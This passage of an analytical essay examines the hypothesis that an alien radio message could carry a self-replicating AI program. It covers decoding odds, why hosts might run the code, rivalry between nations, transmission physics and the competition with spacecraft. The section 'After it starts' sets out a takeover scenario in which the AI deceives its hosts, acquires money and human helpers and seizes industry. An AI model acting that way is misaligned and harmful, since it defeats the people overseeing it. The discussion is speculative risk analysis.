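Carrigan's computer virus would skip nearly all of these stages. A computer would record the signal for analysis, and the data would take control of that computer without anyone decoding a symbol. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan mentioned the main objection, that "idiosyncratic computer logic and code constitute an impenetrable firewall", and proposed ways to test it.

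Leech tested it with arithmetic. He assumed that the attack would exploit a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside memory for and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. If the excess lands in exactly the right place, it can make the computer start running instructions from the signal. The sender would have to guess three things:

- how the program's memory is laid out, for which Leech allowed 10^8 possibilities;
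- the address where the computer will find the alien instructions, with 10^9 possibilities;
- a set of instructions that works on the receiver's computer, does damage and spreads to others. Leech allowed 800 bytes for this and guessed that one string in 10^1991 would do.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then

10^-8 × 10^-9 × 10^-1991 = 10^-2008.

Leech rounded the number of possible 800-byte strings up to 10^2000. The number is about 10^1927, so his answer should be about 10^-1935, which makes no practical difference to the alien's chances. Trying every combination of just the first two guesses would take about 80 million years at the speed he assumed. Human hackers avoid this problem because they can study the software they attack, or at least test how it responds to input, but a sender light-years away can do neither.

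Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, compared the idea to sabotaging a neighbour's new laptop with programs for a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. He calculated that in 2018 aliens more than 40 light-years away would not know that humans had personal computers, and those more than 80 light-years away would not know about computers of any kind. The virus would also need time to travel back, so for it to have reached Earth by 2018, these distances would have to be halved. In 2003, SC Magazine quoted his direct reply to Carrigan that signal averaging was "like a microbe filter". But he admitted to Space.com that signal averaging protects optical searches less well, since they could record a long series of laser flashes as ones and zeros.

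Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, called Carrigan's idea the most bizarre movie-plot threat yet in a blog post, *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (2005), and linked to a rebuttal. He returned to the subject in *Malware from Space* (2018), after Hippke and Learned's paper came out, but wrote only that he thought "we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs" and did not discuss whether the message itself might be a malicious AI.

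The critics were right about a virus that gets no help from the receiver. A commenter at Centauri Dreams went further and argued that if a signal did work as a virus, this would be strong evidence that it had not come from aliens.

Most of these arguments, including Leech's, fail if people run the program on purpose. Turchin reports that programmers also objected to Carrigan that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, but this doesn't help if someone deliberately loads the data as a program. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's 2018 post, pointed out that all universal computers are equivalent, so the aliens don't need to know which ones we use.

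Three of the critics' points still apply:

- **Averaging.** Current radio searches would miss the contents of the message at first. This delays the attack, but it would not stop astronomers who had noticed the beacon.
- **Comprehension.** Shostak expects a real message to be about as understandable to us as a digital television signal would have been to Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. This is the best of the remaining objections, though nobody designed digital television to teach Marconi how to watch it.
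- **The one-way channel.** The sender cannot correct mistakes or see how the receivers react. It can test the program on its own copy of the simple computer, but it cannot try out its lessons or its promises on humans.

A weaker version of Leech's point about networks also holds. An alien AI would start with no knowledge of the internet, human languages or the computer simulating the one it runs on. It would have to learn about them from whatever its hosts let it see. Turchin assumes the hosts would give it data about the outside world, and he counts this among the things the message must persuade them to do.

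### Why would anyone run it?

Turchin imagines four kinds of bait: an offer of help with medicine and energy, a promise of power over other recipients, a warning about an enemy that humans can resist only by joining an alliance, and an invitation to connect to a galactic internet. He accepts that such an offer might be genuine, which is part of its appeal.

All four depend on words about the world, which are difficult to teach, and a generous offer from a stranger might make people suspicious. But bait may not be necessary. Turchin thinks that if tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would probably run it out of curiosity. He also imagines a message that appears addressed to someone else, which people would decode because they thought they were eavesdropping.

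David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, asked a more general version of the same question in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which proposes rewriting the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are not. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or, approximately, a factory. A programmable constructor carries out different tasks when given different instructions, and a universal constructor could carry out any task that a programmable constructor can.

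Deutsch wondered whether human civilisation is a universal constructor. It would be one if, for each possible task *A*, there were a message *M*(*A*) from space that would cause us to carry out *A* reliably once the materials had also arrived. We would also have to be ready afterwards to do the same for another message and task.

Deutsch supposed that the crucial part of the message would be the preamble, which gets us to follow the instructions. It might threaten to destroy us, or offer the secret of immortality if we passed a test. He did not think that either would be enough. We might obey once, but the message would also have to change our civilisation so that nobody later had ideas that made us unwilling to keep obeying. He hoped that humans are more than a universal constructor, because we may not want to carry out arbitrary instructions for an arbitrarily long time, and so "cannot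 be programmed" to do it.

Deutsch considered whether the message might trick us into building a more straightforward and obedient universal constructor, and then something that would destroy us. He doubted that such a trick could work with high reliability. This is very close to Turchin's scenario, in which the AI takes the place of the constructor.

He may well be right, but a self-replicating information probe does not need to meet his standard. Its sender wants one particular task, to run this program, and needs humans to do it only once. If the AI then gains control, nobody has to keep obeying. The trick does not have to be reliable either. Suppose that a message reaches *n* civilisations and each has an independent chance *p* of being converted. The chance that at least one of them is converted is

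1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With the earlier figures of 500 receivers and a one in a hundred chance of conversion at each, the chance of at least one conversion is over 99%, so the sender can tolerate failure at most receivers.

The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that each civilisation's chance of success is independent. If one civilisation fails to decode the message because the lessons are bad, the others may well fail for the same reason. Sending it to more targets helps when the obstacle is local, such as a cautious government, but much less if the design rests on a mistake about how the receivers think.

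### Rivals

The same arithmetic applies to people on one planet. If 10,000 groups have the program and each has one chance in 10,000 of running it, the chance that at least one will run it is about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show that somebody could well run the program even if almost every group is careful. McConnell expects many people to be involved, since anyone with an internet connection and an idea could try to decode the message. He points out that individuals or small teams created many popular programming languages, and thinks the most important contributions may come from people outside SETI. How many groups get the program depends on the rules for announcing a discovery and sharing the data.

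Rivalry can make each group more willing to take the risk. In Turchin's example, everyone knows that country A has received a message from the Andromeda Galaxy and is trying to decipher it. Other countries build radio telescopes and point them at the same galaxy for fear of missing a strategic advantage. Country A may swear that it will never run the code and beg the others not to, but they cannot know whether it is telling the truth. Running a program is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because it can be done in a basement without anyone outside noticing. Even a government that would prefer nobody to run the program might run it rather than let a rival go first.

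Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) argues by analogy with human history that states would compete over any technology a detection might bring. Its examples include the theft of nuclear weapons secrets in the 1940s and 1950s, and the Byzantine Empire's industrial espionage to learn how China made silk. The value of an alien program is less certain, since it might be worthless or might kill whoever ran it.

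Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, is more optimistic about how the world would respond to a detection. In an interview with The Planetary Society (2022), he discussed a paper that takes a more nuanced and positive view. Cooper thinks that fighting over a message or hoarding it could be the greatest risk in SETI, but he also sees a reason for hope, because astronomers are supposed to have an observatory elsewhere in the world confirm a signal. More than one country would therefore probably have access to it from the start, although military scientists might keep a detection to themselves. In this scenario, sharing the message reduces the fear that one country has a secret advantage, but it also increases the number of people who could run the program.

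### After it starts

What happens next depends on how capable the AI is and how much access its hosts give it. Turchin thinks that people who have never dealt with a superintelligence will overestimate their ability to control one. He expects it to deceive them, acquire money and human helpers, and use these to gain control of industry, possibly within weeks. He takes this part of the scenario from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it rests on the analogy that a superintelligence could fool adults as easily as adults fool children. One of McConnell's readers replied that a program on an isolated computer is harmless, but that people might deliberately let it out, which could be the real danger.

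If the AI does win and rebroadcasts the same signal, the next planet will receive the original lessons and program, without any mistakes that humans made in their translation.

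## How large would the message be, and how long would it take to send?

The time the next civilisation needs to receive the message depends on the length of the program. Nobody knows that length, because no superintelligence exists to measure. The published guesses use the sizes of other things, such as a person's memories or a genome.

Turchin overstates the case in crediting Carrigan with showing that a human mind takes up about one gigabyte (8 billion bits) and a person's memories about 2.5 gigabytes. Centauri Dreams, in its summary of Carrigan's 2006 paper, lists a desktop operating system at 1 gigabyte, an education up to graduate school at 1 to 10 gigabytes, and a lifetime of pictures, stored once a minute, at 1,000 gigabytes. None of these is the size of a program that can think. Carrigan also imagined sending all the world's information (12 exabytes, or 12 billion gigabytes) along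 with a profile of everyone alive, for a total of 25 exabytes. The profiles work out at about 2 gigabytes per person, so Turchin's figure for memories may describe a person's records instead.

The human genome, whose size has been measured, fits in 0.78 gigabytes at two bits for each of its roughly 3.1 billion base pairs. Carrigan put its effective content at 0.05 gigabytes. Gurzadyan's limit of 12.5 gigabytes is too loose to be useful.

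One argument for a small message is that the human genome holds the plan for a brain in less than a gigabyte, so a seed AI could be just as small. But a cell reads the genome using chemistry that a computer would need a lot of computation to simulate. The brain then needs a body and years of learning. By Moravec's figures, each eye sends the brain about 10 million results a second. At one bit each, two eyes would deliver about 1,000 terabytes in twenty years of waking life, over a million times the size of the genome. Much of that data is repetitive, but the genome alone doesn't give a newborn the abilities needed to take over a planet.

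Current AI models are much larger. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they fill 2.1 terabytes, or about 2,700 genomes. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to about 525 gigabytes, probably with some loss of quality. Mistral Large 4 is not a superintelligence, and its makers had no reason to shrink it for transmission to another star, so a message containing a superintelligence could be larger or smaller. Even a sender with a finished superintelligence could not be sure it had found the shortest version. As *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016) notes, nobody can compute the theoretical minimum length, called the Kolmogorov complexity.

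### From size to time

The table shows how long one complete copy would take at three data rates. The one-megabyte seed is an invented example.

| Message | 100 bits a second | 1 megabit a second | 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 22 hours | 8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |
| 2.1 terabytes | 5,300 years | 194 days | 4.7 hours |

Turchin chose 100 bits a second so that the sender could repeat "around 1 gigabit in a year". At that rate, the sender could actually transmit about 3.2 gigabits in a year, but that is still only 0.4 gigabytes, less than half of the one-gigabyte mind. The sender would need about 250 bits a second to repeat a gigabyte every year, and about 530,000 bits a second to repeat a program the size of Mistral Large 4.

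The vulnerable period sets a looser limit. If it lasts 30 years, a receiver at 100 bits a second can collect at most 12 gigabytes. Sending 2.1 terabytes in that time would require about 18,000 bits a second.

### What sets the rate

*The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) gives the example of the New Horizons spacecraft, which sent its data back from Pluto using 24 watts of transmitter power and a 2.1-metre dish. A 70-metre dish on Earth received the signal at only one or two kilobits a second, so sending 6 gigabytes took 15 months.

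Engineers work out how much power arrives with the Friis transmission equation:

*P*r = *P*t × *A*t × *A*r / (λ² × *r*²)

*P*t is the transmitter's power, *A*t and *A*r are the areas of the sending and receiving dishes, λ is the wavelength and *r* is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Shorter wavelengths deliver more power because they make a narrower beam. Making both dishes ten times wider increases the received power 10,000 times.

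Most of the disagreement between studies of the same link comes from these quantities. Bailer-Jones cites two designs for sending data home from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. Parkin's would manage 266 bits a second and Lubin's 390 million. Lubin assumed a fifth of the power, but a 30-metre transmitter instead of a 4.1-metre one, and a receiver equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres wide instead of 30 metres:

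1/5 × (30/4.1)² × (10,000/30)² ≈ 1.2 million.

The two data rates differ by a factor of about 1.5 million, so power and dish size explain nearly all of the difference. The sender of a replicating message can choose only the transmitting equipment, because the receivers will have built their telescopes for other purposes.

Noise also limits the rate, because telescopes pick up radiation from the sky and from their own electronics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much information can get through. *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* (2017) uses his formula as the classical upper bound:

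*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies in use, in hertz), and *S* and *N* are the signal power and noise power. When the signal and noise are equally strong, each hertz of bandwidth can carry one bit a second. When the signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise, each hertz can carry 0.014 bits a second.

A weak signal can make up for this by using more bandwidth, but a wider band also lets in more noise. However wide the band, each bit therefore needs a minimum amount of energy at the receiver:

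*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the noise temperature, a measure of how much noise there is per hertz. *The Andromeda Study* (2017) gives a minimum of 7.66 × 10^-23 joules per bit at 8 degrees above absolute zero. At that price, a whole gigabyte takes less than a trillionth of a joule. Interstellar messages are expensive because almost all of the energy misses the receiving dish.

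For light and X-rays, the maximum bit rate depends on how many photons arrive. A photon's arrival time can also carry information, so *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) is too strict when it argues that the bit rate can't be much higher than the photon rate because a photon is either present or absent. A photon that arrives in one of 1,024 possible time slots conveys 10 bits, and Bailer-Jones reports laboratory experiments that reached 10 to 20 bits per photon. But the receivers would have to work out how the sender numbers the slots.

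### Over 1,000 light-years

Fridman (2011), in *SETI*, calculated what a radio transmitter of 10^12 watts could send over this distance if it broadcast equally in all directions. His receiver was the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which has since collapsed. The calculation goes as follows:

1. At 1,000 light-years, the power has spread over a sphere of 1.1 × 10^39 square metres, which leaves 8.9 × 10^-28 watts per square metre.
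2. Arecibo's effective area of about 29,000 square metres collects 2.6 × 10^-23 watts.
3. The noise temperature is 32 degrees above absolute zero, so each bit needs at least 3.1 × 10^-22 joules. Shannon's limit is therefore about 0.085 bits a second.

Fridman found that a simple signal without error-correcting codes would carry about 0.01 bits a second. At that rate, a gigabyte would take 25,000 years to send. He gives 120,000 years for a human genome, which he counts as 12 billion bits, but at the same rate it would take about 38,000 years.

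His transmitter would use a hundred-thousandth as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Raising the rate to Turchin's 100 bits a second would take 10^16 watts, a tenth of the power of that sunlight.

Aiming the signal greatly reduces the power needed. At a frequency of one gigahertz, a dish like Arecibo concentrates its power about 4 million times, so the sender could transmit 100 bits a second with 2.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Sending one gigabyte would then take about 54 terawatt-hours. But the beam would cover little more than one star, and by Fridman's count there are about 2.3 million stars broadly like the Sun within 1,000 light-years. Aiming at all of them at once would take over half as much power as broadcasting in every direction, so aiming saves little if the sender doesn't know where the receivers are.

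X-rays make an even narrower beam. Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, argue that the best wavelength for a directed link is about one nanometre, because the size of atoms limits how smooth a mirror can be. At one bit per photon, and ignoring losses to gas and dust, they give a simple rule:

data rate ≈ *P* × *D*t² × *D*r² / *d*²

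Here *P* is the power in watts, *D*t and *D*r are the widths of the two mirrors in metres, and *d* is the distance in parsecs. With one megawatt and 10-metre mirrors, the rate at 1,000 light-years (307 parsecs) is about 106,000 bits a second. A gigabyte would take 21 hours to send and use 21 megawatt-hours. The radio link needs over two million times as much energy.

But the sender has to know exactly where the planet will be in 1,000 years. The beam would be narrower than the Sun when it arrived, and a planet moving as fast as the Earth would cross it in about ten hours. Hippke and Forgan therefore expect a first attempt to use a wider beam. Widening it to cover an entire orbit like the Earth's would cut the rate to one or two bits a second, and restoring the rate to 100 bits a second would take up to 100 megawatts. The receivers would also need a 10-metre X-ray mirror in space, since the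 atmosphere blocks X-rays. The largest collecting area among the X-ray telescopes Hippke and Forgan list is 0.45 square metres, less than a hundredth of that mirror's.

### Over 2.5 million light-years

For a message to the Andromeda Galaxy, Hippke and Forgan assume 100-metre mirrors and a gigawatt of X-rays, and calculate a data rate of 100 kilobits a second. At that rate, a gigabyte would take 22 hours to send and a program the size of Mistral Large 4 about 5.3 years. Aiming is again the difficulty, because the beam would arrive only one or two times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The sender would have to pick one planetary system out of perhaps a trillion stars and hope that it had X-ray astronomers when the message arrived 2.5 million years later.

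To reach whoever happens to be in another galaxy, the sender has to cover all of it. Radio is better for this, because a joule produces far more photons at radio wavelengths. For Fridman's Arecibo-sized receiver to get 100 bits a second, about 9 × 10^-24 watts must fall on each square metre. Covering a circle 150,000 light-years across at that intensity takes 1.4 × 10^19 watts, or 140 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. This is less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's total output, so a civilisation with a Dyson sphere could easily supply it. An AI that had taken over only the Earth's power stations would first have to build collectors in space.

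Turchin also suggests that, to send a message even further, a civilisation could enclose a billion stars in Dyson spheres and use its galaxy as a picture, with one star for each pixel. He thinks this could send about a gigabyte over billions of light-years. If each star is either on or off, a billion of them hold only an eighth of a gigabyte, so each pixel would need 256 levels of brightness to reach his figure. The sender would also have to correct for the galaxy's rotation, which would slowly scramble the picture.

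### Is it cheap?

Carrigan argued that existing technology can send large amounts of information inexpensively at the speed of light. He was right for a short link with a known receiver. Gurzadyan gives 0.1 joules as the energy needed to send 10^11 bits (12.5 gigabytes) over one parsec between two dishes like Arecibo, but that is roughly the energy needed for a single bit. The whole message would need about 10^10 joules, which is still only about 3 megawatt-hours. The energy needed grows with the square of the distance and with the number of places the sender has to cover.

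Carrigan also considered sending the message as an object. He noted that a 5-millimetre ball of DNA could store about 25 exabytes, and estimated that matter and radio would cost about the same per bit if the matter travelled at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) points out that launch energy depends on speed and not on distance, so beyond some distance an object uses less energy than a beam. It also notes that an object needs a speed of about 20 kilometres a second to leave the solar system, which is roughly seven times the speed in Carrigan's estimate. Even at 20 kilometres a second, an object would take 15 million years to travel 1,000 light-years.

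The sender also has to keep transmitting. *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026) expects serious attempts at interstellar communication to last centuries or even millennia, and models the cost as

total cost = running cost per year × years + fixed costs.

In this model, the length of the message does not directly affect the cost of sending it. For the same cost, a sender who transmits at 100 bits a second for 10,000 years can repeat a one-gigabyte message about 4,000 times, but a 2.1-terabyte message less than twice. Fewer receivers will be able to collect all of the longer message.

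### Errors and compression

Fridman's rates allow one wrong bit in 100,000, or about 80,000 in a gigabyte. If the receivers record three copies and take the majority value of each bit, they should be left with two or three errors. With five copies, the chance of any error is less than one in 10,000, if the errors are independent. At Turchin's rate, recording five copies would take nearly 13 years.

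An error-correcting code works better because it adds bits, calculated from the rest of the message, that let receivers find and repair mistakes. Fridman's figures imply that a good code would let the same transmitter send a simple binary signal nearly nine times as fast. He left out such a code because receivers would struggle to guess the scheme. *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018) likewise assumes that sophisticated codes are not feasible for first contact, because the two sides have not agreed on one.

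If the sender teaches the code first, as McConnell proposes, only the lessons have to be sent without the code, and they could be short. The 75-kilobit message that Busch and Reddick tested would take under 13 minutes to send at 100 bits a second, so a sender could repeat it 100 times in less than a day.

Error-correcting codes also make the message longer, sometimes by more than engineers allow for. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) sets aside a fifth of the received symbols for error correction on a link where noise would flip about one bit in nine. That looks optimistic, because Shannon's theory implies that about half would be needed if the receiver decides each bit separately.

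The sender can save far more by compressing the data. McConnell's example is the Blue Marble photograph of the Earth, which takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed, 12.9 with a method that keeps every detail, and 0.4 with one that loses some detail but leaves the picture recognisable. Ordinary program code can't lose detail in this way and still work, but an AI model can lose a little, which is why rounding its parameters works.

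Compressed data looks random because compression removes patterns. If 90% of the bits in a file are zeros, a good compression program can shrink every 1,000 bits to about 470, in which ones and zeros are equally common. If they were not, or if any bit helped to predict the next, the program could shrink the file further. A reader without the key therefore has no patterns to help decode the message, but could still tell that somebody had sent the signal. Hippke and Forgan reject, for practical links, the claim that perfectly efficient communication would look just like the glow of a hot object. A sensible sender would use a narrow band, or at least skip the frequencies that interstellar gas absorbs, which would leave sharp-edged gaps that nature does not produce.

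### The receiver's computers

Once the receivers have the whole program, they need a computer fast enough to run it. By Moravec's estimate, a simulated machine that performed one trillion operations per second would run a human mind at a tenth of its normal speed. If each useful operation took 1,000 steps on the simulated machine, the mind would run at one ten-thousandth of normal speed, no faster than a Cray 2 could have run it in 1989.

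A plain Turing machine would be too slow to run a large program because it moves along its tape one square at a time. A 2.1-terabyte program fills about 17 trillion squares. At a trillion steps per second, the machine would need 17 seconds to cross them once, and it might have to cross many of them repeatedly. The loader that Turchin mentions is therefore essential, since it can set up a computer that directly accesses any part of its memory. Finding enough memory is easier. A current AI chip has a few hundred gigabytes at most, so about ten of them could hold the program.

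A small seed needs far less memory, but it has to learn. If it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need about twenty years at Moravec's 10 trillion instructions per second, or 6 × 10^21 instructions in total. That would take 200 years on a computer that runs a trillion per second, and less than two hours on one that runs 10^18, about the speed of the largest supercomputers today.

Present methods of training AI need much more computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Training a model the size of Mistral Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens, using all its parameters for each token, would take about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, or four years on the same supercomputer. Unless the seed learns far more efficiently than current AI, it could take a very long time to do anything on a home computer, and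 the people most likely to get it working are those with large data centres.

A large message can include what the program has learned about physics, engineering and perhaps other civilisations. Even a finished superintelligence would have to study its hosts. Most of the knowledge it brought would help it after the takeover, when it had to build transmitters, but a small seed program might work out much of that itself.

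The sender could also combine the two by transmitting a small seed and, on another frequency, a large library for the seed to read once it is running. The hosts would not have to understand the library or know what it was for. The seed could ask them to build a larger receiver, as in Turchin's galactic internet bait. A dish ten times as wide collects 100 times as much power, so the sender could transmit the library 100 times as fast as the seed and get 2.1 terabytes across in 53 years instead of 5,300.

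## When would a message spread further than spacecraft?

A sender that spends decades or millennia transmitting a program could also launch spacecraft in that time. The spacecraft are slower, but they can settle any star system they reach, whether or not anyone lives there. The message gives the sender an advantage only if it reaches enough receivers before the spacecraft arrive.

### The outer shell

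Suppose that a civilisation begins to broadcast in every direction on the day its first ships leave. After a time *t*, the signals fill a sphere of radius *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The ships travel at speed *v* and have settled a smaller sphere of radius *vt*. The outer shell is the region between the two, which the signals have reached and the ships have not. Since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, the shell's share of the signal-filled volume is

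(*c*³*t*³ − *v*³*t*³) / *c*³*t*³ = 1 − (*v*/*c*)³.

The time cancels out, so this share stays the same as both spheres grow. But the signal's head start grows with distance. At a distance *d*, the ships arrive *d*/*v* − *d*/*c* after the signal.

| Speed of ships | Share in the outer shell | Head start at 1,000 light-years | Head start at 2.5 million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
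| 80% | 48.8% | 250 years | 625,000 years |
| 90% | 27.1% | 111 years | 28 × 10⁴ years |
| 99% | 3.0% | 10 years | 25,000 years |

Matthew Barnett, who uses the same geometry to argue that listening could be dangerous, gives 28.1% for ships at 90% of light speed. This is a subtraction error. The ships have settled 72.9%, which leaves 27.1%.

At 100 bits a second, a civilisation could receive a one-gigabyte program about four times in ten years. But a 2.1-terabyte program would take 5,300 years at that rate, so anywhere within about 525,000 light-years, ships travelling at 99% of light speed would arrive before the first copy was complete.

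The formula assumes that signals and ships leave a single origin at the same time and that space does not expand. If the signals leave earlier, the shell is thicker. If they left 10,000 years before ships that have now been travelling for a million years at 99% of light speed, the shell's share would be 5.8% instead of 3.0%. In a disc-shaped galaxy, the share is smaller. Once the spheres are much wider than the disc's thickness, the number of stars inside them grows with the square of the radius, and the share falls to 1 − (*v*/*c*)², which is 75% for ships at half the speed of light and 2% for ships at 99%.

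The formula also uses the overall speed of the expansion, including stops. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes probes that fly 100 light-years at 1% of light speed, then spend 1,000 years building a factory and new probes. Each flight takes 10,000 years, so the stops slow the expansion only slightly, to 0.91% of light speed. If the probes flew at 99% of light speed, each flight would take 101 years, but with the same 1,000-year stops the expansion would advance at only 9% of light speed. A fast expansion therefore requires fast probes and either very long flights or very short stops.

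### Expansionist civilisations

The formula describes one civilisation, but there may be many. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of how they would fill the universe. In this model, a civilisation is "grabby" if it expands at the same speed as others of its kind, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

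Hanson and colleagues use the model to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If life has to pass several very unlikely steps before it becomes technological, the chance that it has passed them all grows as the time available raised to the number of steps. With six steps, close to their middle estimate, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2⁶ = 64. Most civilisations should therefore appear much later than ours, on planets that stay habitable for much longer. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by a deadline, which exists because expansionist civilisations will fill the universe and nobody like us can arise in the space they have taken.

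They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and could meet us in 200 million to 2 billion years. The receivers of any message must therefore live in the part that is still empty. If expansionist civilisations arise at random and have settled a share *s* of the universe, the share of the remaining space that at least one signal has reached is

1 − (1 − *s*)^((*c*/*v*)³ − 1).

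This follows because each civilisation's signals cover (*c*/*v*)³ times as much space as its ships do. With 45% of the universe settled, signals would have reached 98% of the rest if the ships travel at half the speed of light. That share falls to 43% at 80% of the speed of light, 20% at 90% and 1.8% at 99%. These figures assume that every expansionist civilisation broadcasts from the start and that its signals stay readable between galaxies.

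Hanson and colleagues think the ships are fast because slow expansion would leave large, visible regions in our sky, and astronomers have found none. But their argument works for any speed from about 75% of light speed up, and at 75% the outer shell still makes up 58% of the signal-filled volume. It also assumes that settled regions are easy to see, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes, arguing that machines could expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes to settled regions might be subtle and the expansion slower.

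### How fast could the ships go?

Engineering gives a stronger reason to expect fast ships. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also settle other galaxies, using technology that known physics allows. Their self-replicating payload, including its AI, weighs 30 grams, though they also consider a 500-ton one.

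A launcher that stays at home supplies the initial speed, so each probe carries fuel only for slowing down. This saves an enormous amount of mass because the fuel needed grows exponentially with the change in speed. By their calculation, a fusion rocket that brings 30 grams to rest from 80% of light speed must start at about 13,600 kilograms. To stop the same payload from 99%, it would need more than a trillion kilograms. They therefore match each speed to a different rocket:

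- nuclear fission for 50% of light speed, with a probe of 35 tons;
- nuclear fusion for 80%, with a probe of 15 tons;
- antimatter for 99%, with a probe of 5 kilograms.

They also consider a one-kilogram probe with no main rocket. It leaves at 99% of light speed for a very distant galaxy, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows it relative to the galaxies around it.

The energy would come from a Dyson sphere made of material from Mercury, which self-replicating machines could take apart in about 31 years. Even with the fusion design, which needs the most energy, six hours of the sphere's output would launch two probes at each of the roughly 760 million galaxies within reach.

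The main objection to the replicating message is that an AI able to send ships at 99% of light speed would gain little by broadcasting. The broadcast would have only a short head start and would reach only a thin shell of space beyond the ships. Turchin accepts that such ships would make the attack he describes useless, along with every kind of SETI, because the aliens would arrive together with the first evidence that they exist.

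But nobody has built any part of this system. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of an exploding grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must leave for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31 to the power of 10, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy.

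The launcher is another difficulty. One proposed design is a coilgun, which uses magnetic coils to push an object along a barrel. Even if the probe accelerated at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, the barrel would have to be 3.7 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach 99% of light speed. Reaching half the speed of light would require a barrel about 14 million kilometres long. Lasers or particle beams could replace the barrel, but they would have to push the probe without destroying it.

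The expansion of space also gives signals an advantage over spacecraft. Armstrong and Sandberg find that a probe launched at 99% of light speed can eventually reach galaxies that are now 13.3 billion light-years away. With their figures for the expansion, a signal sent today could reach about 15.5 billion light-years. Probes would therefore never reach 36% of the volume that signals could cover, whereas without expansion the gap at any given time would be only 3%. Probes could reach most of the missing volume by stopping on the way and launching again at full speed, but this would require new launchers.

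Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted the case for fast ships in an online discussion with Armstrong in 2018. He liked the calculations, but thought it reasonable to keep something like a 10% chance that settlement would be slower than two-thirds of light speed, and a 30% chance that it would be slower than 90% of light speed. A design that deals with the known problems may still run into unknown ones. At two-thirds of light speed, the outer shell contains 70% of the signal-filled volume. By the end of the exchange, he conceded that he had been too pessimistic about fast settlement, and that ships were "pretty unlikely" to be slow enough for the danger from SETI to matter.

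### A narrow target

Even slow spacecraft can spread without a vulnerable civilisation to receive them, but a message has to reach a civilisation during its vulnerable period, which might last no more than a century or two.

Hanson and colleagues put the Earth's habitable lifetime at about 5.4 billion years. A vulnerable period of 200 years is one part in 27 million of that. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and if every one produced a single civilisation at a random time in a habitable lifetime like Earth's, about 9,000 civilisations would be vulnerable at any moment. If only one star in a million did, there would usually be no vulnerable civilisations for a message to reach, while a ship could still choose from all 250 billion stars.

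If the sender keeps transmitting, each civilisation that enters its vulnerable period can pick up the signal already passing its planet. The period only has to be long enough for people to record, decode and run the program. What limits the number of receivers is how long the broadcast lasts before ships arrive, and how often new civilisations appear:

number of receivers = average head start / average time between new civilisations.

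If the sender is at the centre of a flat galaxy 50,000 light-years in radius, the average star is about 33,000 light-years away. The table shows how many receivers would appear before the ships reached them.

| Speed of ships | Average head start | One new civilisation every 10 years | Every 1,000 years | Every 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 33,000 years | 3,300 | 33 | 0.33 |
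| 80% | 8,300 years | 830 | 8.3 | 0.083 |
| 99% | 340 years | 34 | 0.34 | 0.0034 |

The ten-year column uses an extremely generous rate. Barlow reaches roughly that rate by assuming every suitable planet develops life and then a civilisation that launches probes. Nobody knows how many do, and the true interval could be longer than the age of the galaxy.

The expansionist model makes it less likely that receivers are plentiful. If one civilisation in 1,000 becomes expansionist, there are 999 others for each one that does, and retransmission cannot convert more than those 999. For there to be more receivers per expansionist civilisation, expansion would have to be even rarer. Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 can become expansionist if we are to expect even one other non-expansionist civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. They find such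 a low chance of becoming expansionist depressing, because it would also apply to our descendants.

Turchin answers that most young civilisations may die out. The message needs a steady supply of civilisations with radio telescopes and computers, few of which survive to become senders or settlers. He concludes that receiving such a message would be evidence that civilisations like ours usually go extinct. That evidence would be weaker if most of them stayed at home.

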